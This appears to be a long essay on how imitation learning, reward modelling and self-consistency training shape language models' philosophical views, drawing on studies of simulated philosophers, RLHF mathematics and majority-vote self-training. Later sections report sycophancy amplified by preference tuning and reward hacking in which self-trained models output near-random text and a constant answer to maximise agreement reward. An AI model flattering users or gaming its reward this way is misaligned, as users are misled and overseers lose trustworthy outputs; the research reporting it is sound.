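Each philosopher counts once in the survey, but their weight in a training set depends on how much they write. Most philosophers never publish anything on Newcomb's problem, while some decision theorists return to it for decades. The 48 decision theorists in the survey also had unusual views, with 73% favouring two boxes and 21% favouring one. If each of them writes twenty times as much about the problem as each of the other philosophers, the survey's plurality for two boxes will become a majority in the text, with about 55% favouring two boxes and 26% favouring one.

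Other writing favors the opposite view. The online post with these figures calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong". In training, a thousand words by an enthusiast on a forum count as much as a thousand by a specialist, and an essay that appears on fifty websites may count fifty times unless developers remove the copies. This makes it hard to predict which answer an actual model will assign the highest probability.

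The same applies to whole traditions. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) says that every contemporary language model contains a facsimile of the world's philosophical literature, from every school, culture and age. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, warns that models can reproduce a Western canon and marginalize other traditions. Both could be true, since a model may give a good account of Nagarjuna's views on emptiness when asked for it, yet never mention him when asked simply what exists.

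The PhilPapers figures are not a neutral standard either. About 80% of the 1,785 people who completed the survey placed themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates philosophy in English-speaking universities, and most of the questions came from that tradition.

### Imitating one philosopher

Training on a single author removes most of the disagreement. In an early experiment, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (*Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, who was known for his work on consciousness and free will. They put ten questions to Dennett and the fine-tuned model, collecting four answers to each question from the model without selecting the best. Participants saw all five answers to a question and had to guess which was Dennett's, so random guessing would be right 20%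 of the time.

The researchers expected experts on Dennett to be right at least 80% of the time, but the 25 experts scored 51%. Readers of a philosophy blog, most of whom had graduate degrees in the subject, scored 48%. People recruited from the general public scored 24%, which was not reliably better than guessing.

The model was not simply repeating Dennett's text. Schwitzgebel and colleagues searched its answers for strings of six or more words that also appeared in the training text and found only 21, mostly stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question".

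On free will, 11 of the experts chose a machine answer and 8 chose Dennett's real one. Dennett had told the questioner that being able to ask for reasons already showed free will, and joked about having to institutionalise anyone who lost it. The machine answer began by distinguishing different kinds of freedom, a standard opening for philosophers who, like Dennett, think free will is compatible with determinism. It was more typical of Dennett than his own answer, as one would expect from a system that learns frequencies. The result also shows the limits of the test, because resemblance to a good philosopher is only indirect evidence of good philosophy.

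The imitation also failed badly in places. One answer said it was very unlikely that chimpanzees can suffer, then that you can't treat a dog badly, and in the next sentence that you can. Experts rated that answer 1.2 out of 5 for resemblance to Dennett. Current models rarely contradict themselves so crudely. The answers were too short to test whether the model could sustain an argument, but the experiment does show how little text it takes to move a general imitator towards one thinker. Dennett's works came to about three million tokens, the word-sized pieces in which models process text, whereas GPT-3 had trained on hundreds of billions of words.

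### Giving models the philosophers' questionnaires

A perfect imitator should reproduce a population's disagreements as well as its average. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) tested this in *Can Machines Philosophize?* using a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated their agreement with 30 statements from 0 to 100. Many of the statements concern scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, or instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for prediction. The researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to play each of the 535 respondents in turn. The model predates the survey's publication, so it cannot have memorised the results.

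The average answers of real and simulated respondents were fairly close, differing on a typical statement by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. For "Electrons exist", the physicists' averages differed by only 0.3 points, but the gap was 24.6 points for a statement that general relativity is a tool and does not reveal an underlying order of nature. The match is more impressive for the physicists because their prompts included only details such as field and experience, while the philosophers' prompts included each person's declared position in the debate.

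The model was worse at reproducing the disagreements. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, was 14.7 points larger among the real physicists than among the simulated ones, and 12.2 points larger among the philosophers. Real people's scores were often spread evenly across the scale or concentrated at one end, while the simulated scores clustered around a middle value. The simulated people also sided more consistently with realism or instrumentalism across the statements. A sociologist who relied on the simulated scores would get the average opinion roughly right but badly underestimate how much people disagree.

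More recent models have the same weakness. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) asked models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer the PhilPapers questions as 277 real philosophers would, based on each philosopher's profile. The real philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers. The models also exaggerated how much specialists in a field agree with each other.

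Part of this result follows from the temperature, which Shi and Haupt set to 0. Suppose 73% of decision theorists take two boxes, and a model estimates this proportion correctly. It is then given the profiles of 100 decision theorists, with no further clue to how each would answer. At temperature 0 it will answer "two boxes" for all 100, so its answers will show no disagreement, although about 27 of them would say something else. The setting can also make answers to different questions look more strongly linked than they are, because it removes the exceptions.

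Shi and Haupt also tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on philosophers' answers to an earlier PhilPapers survey. Tuning brought the pattern of links between questions closer to the human one, but it reduced the variance of the model's answers from 0.042 to 0.028, further below the human figure of 0.062.

Other researchers have asked models for their own answers, without telling them whom to imitate. David Freeborn, a professor at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the 2020 survey to a range of models and found that they often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the models favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. Philosophers split almost evenly, with 48% for eating meat and about 45% for the other two combined. The models also favoured reasons over value as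 the most basic normative concept, whereas 37% of philosophers chose value and 25% chose reasons.

An informal test, *The AIs seem like EAs* (May 2026), suggests the same. It tested seven models, some at several settings, with questions about giving money and about the morally best jobs. The answers leaned strongly towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. On jobs, the models usually gave no concrete answer until the prompt required them to pick one.

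Counting how many professional philosophers hold each view would not predict these answers. In another informal test, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, DeepSeek-R1 chose Platonism, the view that abstract objects such as numbers exist. Slightly more philosophers reject that view than accept it. One answer proves little, but it fits the point that the majority view in text can differ from the majority view among philosophers. Freeborn suggests that training data and developers' instructions to their models may explain the results, and doubts that the answers should be called "beliefs", since they may shift under conversational pressure.

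Agreement among models is also hard to interpret without a human comparison. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used a questionnaire with 119 possible positions and found that models agreed on about half of them, but there are no human norms for the questionnaire. Most of these studies also tested finished products, which developers had already tuned on human preferences, and this tuning probably narrowed the models' opinions. Imitation may therefore explain only part of the lack of disagreement.

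### How an imitator can beat its sources

If the ideal imitator matches the proportions in its training text, it might seem that it can never be better than the people it copies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose k experts contribute equally to the data, and expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). The imitator with the lowest loss is their average:

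f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

If a model samples its answers from the average of the experts' answer distributions, its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's score. For example, a model that copies two players equally often, one who would score 40 and one who would score 60, scores 50 on average.

Lowering the temperature changes this. In a hypothetical chess position, only one of ten legal moves is good. Each player finds it 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine bad moves at random, so each bad move gets less than 7% of the choices. An imitator that samples will play the good move 40% of the time, as the players do, but an imitator that takes the most likely move will always play it. This works because the players' mistakes are spread over many moves, so no bad move is as common as the good one. Zhang and colleagues call it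 "transcendence" when a model outperforms every expert in its data.

An imitator can also outperform the experts it learns from when they know different things. Suppose one player is perfect in openings and guesses elsewhere, while another is perfect in endgames and guesses elsewhere. In an opening, the first player always plays the right move and the second guesses among all the moves, so the right move is the most likely in their combined play. In an endgame the roles are reversed. An imitator that picks the most likely move therefore plays both phases perfectly.

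To test this in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on written records of online chess games. The models never saw a board or a list of the rules. Each learned only from players below a certain rating, then played 300 games against a chess engine to get its own rating. At a temperature close to 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, as expected if weak players play reasonably until they blunder.

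A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves and think this is why. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same does not hold between 1500 and 2000. Stronger players make fewer scattered errors for the model to cancel out, and it cannot supply understanding that none of the players has.

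### Errors that philosophers share

Philosophers make some scattered errors too. One misreads Kant, another forgets a standard objection, and a third changes the meaning of a word halfway through an argument. A model that learns from thousands of philosophers could avoid most of these slips, and it could combine a logician's knowledge with a historian's. In these respects, it might well do better than any single philosopher in its training data.

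Imitation preserves errors that many philosophers share, and can even make them more frequent. Suppose the right answer to Newcomb's problem is to take one box. A philosopher picked at random from the survey has a 31% chance of being right, and so does an imitator that gives each answer as often as the philosophers do. An imitator that always gives the most common answer is always wrong. If two-boxing is right, that same imitator is always right. Knowing how many philosophers hold each view doesn't tell us which answer is right.

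We have good reasons to expect shared errors in philosophy. Philosophers read the same classics, learn from one another and discuss the same imaginary cases. Irrelevant influences can also shift their judgments in the same direction, as the order of the trolley cases did in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. Averaging the judgments of a thousand people who all saw the cases in the same order would not reduce that shift.

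Even a weak correlation between people's errors greatly reduces the benefit of averaging their judgments. If the errors of n people have an average correlation of r, the average of their judgments is only as reliable as that of n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent people. For a thousand philosophers and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. If the group as a whole is biased toward a wrong answer, adding people makes the average settle more firmly on that answer.

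New ideas are a further problem, because at first only one person holds them. A model trained on the literature of 1962, the year before Gettier's paper, and set to give the most likely answer would probably have repeated that knowledge is justified true belief. It might have been able to construct a Gettier case if asked, but choosing the most likely answer would not have led it to one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show the removal of errors and give no evidence of novel abstract reasoning.

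The chess researchers could also check their result, because chess games have winners. If a model surpassed philosophers by averaging away their mistakes, researchers would have no comparable way to find out.

### Which tradition to imitate

Wei Dai's dilemma is whether to impose one philosophical tradition on everyone or have AI systems reproduce the whole range. It is also a choice about how to train and use an imitator. Cross-entropy training with ordinary sampling comes closest to reproducing the whole range, with each view weighted by the amount of text expressing it. This preserves minority views but also everyone's mistakes, and someone who asks the model for moral advice may get a different philosophy depending on chance or phrasing. Choosing one tradition would be technically easy, as the Dennett experiment suggests, but people in the other traditions never agreed to the choice.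 Always taking the most likely answer isn't neutral, because it favours whichever tradition produced the most text.

One can answer this dilemma by building on Carlsmith's earlier proposal to train on examples of philosophy at the level of the best humans, though he did not make it for that purpose. He is especially interested in cases where someone has to extend a concept or principle to a new situation while making a real decision, which academic papers seldom show. Developers could choose such examples for the quality of the reasoning, regardless of the conclusion.

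Suppose a collection contains the fifty best defences of one-boxing and the fifty best defences of two-boxing. Nearly all their authors state the opposing argument fairly, say which premise they reject and admit the drawbacks of their own view. A model that learns to match the proportions in this collection will defend each choice about half the time, but it will almost always use this method of arguing.

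The reply works only if people can recognise excellent arguments for conclusions they reject. An editor who finds two-boxing obvious may sincerely judge most defences of one-boxing to be confused. A developer can set quotas for each conclusion, as in the collection of a hundred papers, but someone then has to decide which views deserve a quota, since nobody would reserve half the collection for the view that pain is good.

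Philosophers also disagree about method. In the 2020 survey, half of respondents counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods and 29% rejected it, while experimental philosophy had slightly more opponents than supporters. Carlsmith's essay describes reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, as typical of philosophy. But some philosophers reject it, and a commenter on the essay suspects it would be a mistake to build it into the definition of what AI systems should do. A collection in which every excellent example uses reflective equilibrium would settle that dispute in advance, even if it left open how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

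## What a reward model learns when raters disagree

Imitation teaches a model what people write, and preference training adds a judgment of which answer is better. But people disagree when they rate philosophy as well as when they write it, and the reward model has to reduce their disagreement to a single score for each answer. A number that the developer sets partly determines whether the minority's view survives training.

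### From choices to a reward

Suppose 100 raters compare two equally well-written answers to the question about medical experiments on pigs. Answer A concludes that the experiments are wrong, and answer B that they are permissible. Sixty raters choose A and forty choose B. Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

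P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. To fit the rewards, developers penalise the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each rater's choice, as they do with the next word in imitation learning. The average penalty is lowest when the formula gives A a 60% chance, which happens when

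r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Only the gap matters. Rewards of 0.41 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 10.41 and 10.

The same gap can come from two very different groups of raters. In one, all 100 raters are torn, and each would choose A six times out of ten. In the other, 60 are convinced that the experiments are wrong and 40 are convinced that they are not. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers usually assume something like the first case and treat conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared judgment. In philosophy, the second case is often closer to the truth.

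### From the reward to the tuned model

The developer next adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high rewards. Researchers call the model's probabilities for its possible answers its policy, π, and call the policy before this stage the reference policy, π_ref. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalises the tuned model for moving away from the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the tuned model's answers y. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they differ more, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, training could exploit errors in the reward model, a problem known as over-optimisation.

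A little algebra gives the best policy. Define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity that training maximises then equals β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first part is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative, for the same reason that no imitator can beat one that matches the proportions in its text, so the best policy is π\* itself. In other words, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. (Some papers use β for the reciprocal of this number, so that a large β means strong training.)

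For the two answers about pigs, tuning multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.41/β), which is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. The table gives the tuned model's split between A and B from two starting points:

| β | Reference policy 50:50 | Reference policy 20:80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60:40 | 27:73 |
| 0.5 | 69:31 | 36:64 |
| 0.1 | 98:2 | 94:6 |

If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with β = 1 reproduces the raters' split exactly, while training with β = 0.1 on the same raters and reward model makes the policy give the majority's answer almost every time.

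The right-hand column has a different problem. At β = 1, a model that strongly favoured B before tuning still favours B, although most raters prefer A. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that the tuned model matches the raters only if β is 1 and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability. Reference policies rarely do. When they sampled pairs of answers from two small models, the model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect this is due to length, since every extra word lowers a text's probability. They call the near-total loss of a minority view "preference collapse", and note that with no penalty at all, even a 51:49 split among raters would produce a model that always gives the majority's answer.

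Many developers also discard disagreement before they fit the reward model. They collect several choices for each pair of answers and keep only the majority's, so our 60:40 vote goes into the data as a plain win for A. The penalty then keeps falling as A's lead grows, so no finite gap gives the lowest penalty. The original release of HelpSteer2, a public dataset, left out pairs with high disagreement altogether. That may be sensible for requests with a clear best answer, but in philosophy it would remove most of the questions people argue about.

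### Why a hedge can win

Real raters see more than two answers. Add an answer C, which says that both views have merit and leaves it there. Suppose 40% of raters rank the answers A, C, B, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 20% rank them C, A, B. The raters' choices between pairs of answers then come out like this:

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
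| A (wrong) | | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| B (permissible) | 40% | | 40% | 40% |
| C (both have merit) | 60% | 60% | | 60% |

Only a fifth of the raters put C, the hedged answer, first, while two fifths chose A and two fifths chose B. C still has the best average because the raters who favor A or B prefer a hedge to the opposing conclusion.

The average in the last column is the Borda count, a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda counts. Their theorem covers what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater had in mind. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

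When the penalty is at its minimum, the formula's predicted average win rate for each answer must equal the actual one. Otherwise, a small change in that answer's reward would lower the penalty further. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The fitted rewards for the three answers are about 0.27 for C, 0 for A and −0.27 for B. If the model starts out equally likely to give each answer, after tuning it hedges 43% of the time at β = 1 and 93% at β = 0.1.

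A hedge is sometimes the best answer, since the arguments may be balanced. But 80% of these raters think one side is right, and C would win however good the arguments were. Halpern and colleagues mention an old complaint that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Bold philosophical arguments often divide people in this way.

The result also depends on which answers are in the pool. In the 60:40 vote between A and B, adding a clumsy paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below the original gives B the higher reward. A's average win rate stays at 60%, because the same raters prefer it to both versions of B. B still beats A only 40% of the time but always beats its own paraphrase, so its average rises to 70%. Halpern and colleagues explain that such near-copies are common because developers sample the candidate answers from a language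 model, which tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings. Researchers can reduce the effect by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but they then have to define resemblance.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well-off and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model gives this information a low score, even though it matters a great deal to the few who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover people's average strength of preference from comparisons alone. In philosophy, this means that a rater who has found a fatal ambiguity in an argument counts no more against it than a rater who finds it a bit long.

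### What tuning does to the range of opinion

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls with the public's answers. One of the models, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option. On contentious topics it came close to the most common view among liberals and moderates, but didn't reflect the disagreement within either group. OpenAI's untuned models matched the spread of public opinion better. These models are now obsolete, but their behaviour looks much like the bottom row of the table for A and B.

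In free text, a tuned model may hedge instead. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a model's responses to political prompts before and after tuning. The untuned version wrote in a partisan voice, sometimes left-leaning and sometimes right-leaning, while the tuned version acknowledged that the matter was complex, then listed perspectives. The Borda result would lead us to expect this when a hedge is among the candidates. But this is weak evidence for that explanation, because developers also deliberately train models not to take sides on contested issues.

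Other studies found smaller or mixed effects. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) followed an open model, OLMo-2-7B, through its stages of tuning. After tuning, its answers matched respondents' more closely on a global survey of values, but less closely on two other surveys unless the researchers recalibrated its probabilities. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that the arguments several small models gave for particular values were nearly as varied after tuning as before. Perhaps tuning narrows a model's verdicts more than its range of arguments, which would do less damage to its philosophical skill.

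The best-known claim about lost variety is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of many models to 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also often produced much the same ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that unrelated answers are a poor comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. It found that 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. Two essays on opposite sides of Newcomb's problem might well do the same. The original pairs still passed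 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remained, but neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreements came from differences in taste or unclear requests rather than mistakes. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent a close vote with a small gap in rewards, but a reward model has to predict from the text alone that the vote would be close. In the models they tested, the gap was about as large when raters were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's choice. Raters mostly disagreed about things like length and format, so the size of the effect in philosophy is unknown.

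In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) isolated the effect of one-sided feedback on a model. They used questions about everyday decisions that have two defensible answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first, and tuned three models, including GPT-4.1 mini, towards one side. After a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, and usually could no longer tell which of two answers expressed it. Their ability to argue for the other side in free text lasted longer but eventually declined too.

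A philosopher has to be able to state and defend positions they reject. Tuning a model to favour two-boxing changes its disposition, but if the model can no longer recognise a one-boxer's answer, it has lost part of that skill. Dierking and colleagues reversed this loss in one of the models by training it only to recognise which answer fitted which view. Its success at both recognising and adopting the other side rose from near zero to over 90%, and it mostly kept its trained preference. They had deliberately made the original training data completely one-sided, and a 60:40 split among raters might do much less harm.

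### Agreeing with the user

Raters sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. A model is sycophantic if it has learned to endorse users' views even when those views are mistaken. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the policy formula to derive when tuning increases sycophancy. If tuning is light, agreement becomes more common whenever the reference model's agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than its disagreeing ones.

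A slight bias among raters can become a large bias in the tuned model. Suppose a user writes that experiments on pigs are obviously wrong, and 55% of raters prefer the answer that agrees. If the model starts out equally likely to agree or disagree, then after tuning at β = 0.1 it will agree 88% of the time. If raters favor agreement at the same rate when a user says the experiments are obviously fine, the model will agree with that user just as often, so data that covers both sides of the debate equally would not prevent this.

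To measure the bias, Shapira and colleagues used prompts with factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses increased agreement with the mistake on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher, and reduced it on the others.

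Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response endorses a false view, just large enough to stop tuning from increasing sycophancy. But the developer has to know that the view is false. When a user says that experiments on pigs are wrong, nobody can say whether a model that agrees is being sycophantic or correct. A developer can still check whether the model's verdict changes when the user's does. The developer can also have different people write the prompts and rate the answers, since Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the same people do both and so reward agreement with themselves.

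### Ways to keep the disagreement

The most direct remedy is to change what training maximises. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with one that discourages the model from concentrating its probability on a few answers. In theory, the best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), so it reproduces our raters' 60:40 split whatever model training starts from. In practice, they had to limit the change to answers to which the reference model already gave a fairly high probability, because the model would otherwise produce gibberish. With that limit, the distance between the tuned models' preferences and the reward model's was 29% to 41% smaller than after ordinary tuning.

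In Dierking and colleagues' method, the developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training penalises the model for departing from that mixture. In the ideal case, this changes how often the model takes each side but not which answers it favours within a side. That would suit philosophy, since training could keep improving the defences of both positions without eliminating either. So far they have tried the method only in two small experiments, and the developer still has to decide what the mixture should be.

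Reward models can also be trained to predict the range of raters' scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, and these could detect that a dataset mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, even though the ratings weren't labelled by type. A similar model in *Diverging Preferences* was much better than ordinary reward models at distinguishing pairs of answers that divided raters from pairs they agreed on. Comparisons alone do not fully determine such a distribution, because doubling every average and every spread would predict the same choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse labels from other reward models or language model judges.

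It is less obvious how to use the distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest judging each answer cautiously, by the low end of its range of scores. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. One of their reward models ranked the harmful response higher on 32% of these prompts when it used average scores, but on only 13% when it used the low end. For the question about the pigs, however, caution would favor the hedge, C, even more, because A and B each get a very low score from the opposing camp, while nobody ranks C last.

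Developers can also sort raters into groups, by background or pattern of choices, and train a separate reward model for each group, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes. One-boxers and two-boxers would then each have a reward model that strongly favored their view. But the developer still has to choose which reward model to use in training each user's AI. Using the one trained on like-minded raters would be close to deliberate sycophancy, while using the same one for everybody would bring back the original problem. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the second point about such methods in general, arguing that they stop being plural if they end by selecting a single target.

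Changing the voting rule doesn't necessarily help either. Nash learning, which Halpern and colleagues discuss, doesn't score each answer. It looks for a policy that raters would not, on average, reject in favour of any other. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, this policy gives all three answers some probability. But in the example with the hedge, majorities prefer C to both A and B, so the policy always answers C. With only A and B available, it always answers A.

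Using expert raters would remove some bad votes, such as those of people who misread an argument or preferred an answer because it was longer, but the experts would still disagree. Decision theorists favour two-boxing in Newcomb's problem more heavily than other philosophers do, so a developer who hired only decision theorists would get a model that favoured two-boxing more strongly at every value of β. That would be an improvement only if the specialists are right. Experts may be more useful for rating the quality of arguments than for choosing between conclusions.

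All these methods can make a model represent its raters' views more accurately, but even a perfect record of those views would not settle whether the experiments are wrong.

### Representation as the goal

If the question about the pigs has no correct answer, which Carlsmith thinks is plausible for ethics, then a model can't be faulted for reflecting people's views without showing who is right. In that case, the only facts to represent are how people's views divide, so a model that reproduces the 60:40 split has done its job, while one that takes the majority's side 98% of the time misrepresents them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) expresses a related attitude in its title, which ends with the German word for an end in itself. The paper recommends that dataset makers publish each rater's choices as well as the averages, as the makers of HelpSteer2 have since done.

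This reply is good, but it doesn't justify copying raters' choices unchanged. Some of the forty may have chosen B because they believe pigs feel no pain, or because B was better formatted. Those votes rest on factual mistakes or irrelevant preferences even if ethics has no correct answers.

Few people would want every view represented. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that training on a single target wrongly averages away contested judgments. But it argues that developers should start from a set of non-negotiable objectives and admit that this rules out a vast number of people's actual preferences. Someone still has to choose those objectives, and disagreement among raters doesn't show which ones to include.

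When raters are split, a model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time hides the disagreement from each user. An answer that reported the disagreement and explained which premises each side's case depends on would be more useful to every user. Raters might well prefer such an answer to "both views have merit", but they can choose it only if the model has already written one for them to compare.

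## Self-consistency as a substitute for correct answers

Raters disagree about philosophy and good ones are expensive, so a developer may prefer a training signal that needs no raters, such as agreement between answers. A program can check, without an answer key, whether a model gives the same answer each time it is asked a question, whether its answers to different questions fit together, and whether separately built models reach the same conclusion. But rewarding agreement makes sense only if answers that agree are more likely to be right.

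### Majority voting

Majority voting means asking a model the same question many times and keeping the most common final answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others. With 101 attempts, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), summed from k = 51 to k = 101

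where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of 101. When p is 0.6, this comes to about 98%. When p is 0.4, it comes to about 2%.

Voting therefore helps on questions where the model is usually right and hurts where it is usually wrong. A model with a p of 0.6 on 70% of a test's questions and 0.4 on the rest would score 54% with single answers and 69% with votes. But voting would also make it give the wrong answer almost every time on the 30% of questions where p is 0.4.

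Sampling more answers would not help with those questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error. The majority answer in the sample may differ by chance from the model's most likely answer, or the most likely answer may be wrong. A larger sample reduces only the first kind of error.

In mathematics, a developer can compare the results of a few hundred votes with known answers to find out how often the model's most likely answer is right. In philosophy, nobody knows whether that answer is right 60% or 40% of the time. If 61 out of 101 answers are that medical experiments on pigs are wrong, the developer has learned roughly how often the model gives that answer, which depends on the texts it imitated and the raters who tuned it.

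### Training on the majority's answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the vote to set the reward. The model writes 64 attempts at each problem. A program treats the most common final answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to attempts that match it and 0 to the others. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it would with a real answer key, and the updated model supplies the next round of votes. Zuo and colleagues called this test-time reinforcement learning because they trained on the test questions, without the answers.

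A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition. On another mathematics test, it scored nearly as well as it did when trained on the correct answers to the same questions. After training, its single answers were also better than the original model's majority votes, so it had learned more than how to reproduce those votes.

The method worked on AIME even though the first votes picked the right answer to only 37% of the problems. Wrong answers were scattered, which limited the number of incorrect rewards. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at a problem, 17 give the same wrong answer, 10 give the right answer and 73 give various other wrong answers. The vote picks a wrong answer, but those 73 attempts still correctly get a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call such cases "lucky hits" and found that 92% of the rewards were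 correct at the start of training. This figure somewhat overstates the quality of the rewards, because on a problem like this one only wrong attempts earn a 1.

Philosophical questions have fewer possible answers. If the only options are "permissible" and "wrong", all mistaken attempts agree, and a mistaken majority reverses every reward. Zuo and colleagues saw much smaller gains on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Five of their six main models gained between 1.2 and 4.9 points, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4. The small number of options may be part of the reason. Zuo and colleagues put more weight on missing knowledge as a general explanation for small gains, since a smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest problems of one mathematics test but only 17 on the hardest.

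The vote also depends only on the final answer. Two essays that reach the majority's verdict on the pigs get the same reward, even if one is carefully argued and the other changes the subject halfway through. Since philosophical skill is mostly in the argument, training on this reward could improve it only indirectly.

### How self-rewarded training collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried almost the same method in longer training runs. On two collections of mathematics problems, its peak accuracy roughly matched that of training on true answers. On a third, with 17,398 problems, voting did about as well at first, but accuracy on new problems peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on true answers kept improving it slowly.

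The reward jumped at the same moment. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues explain that this behaviour maximises the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. They used a small model, but this reasoning applies to models of any size.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on majority votes among its own answers. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, the model reached the correct amount in its reasoning, 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its attempts at each problem gave the same answer, so it received the full reward both times.

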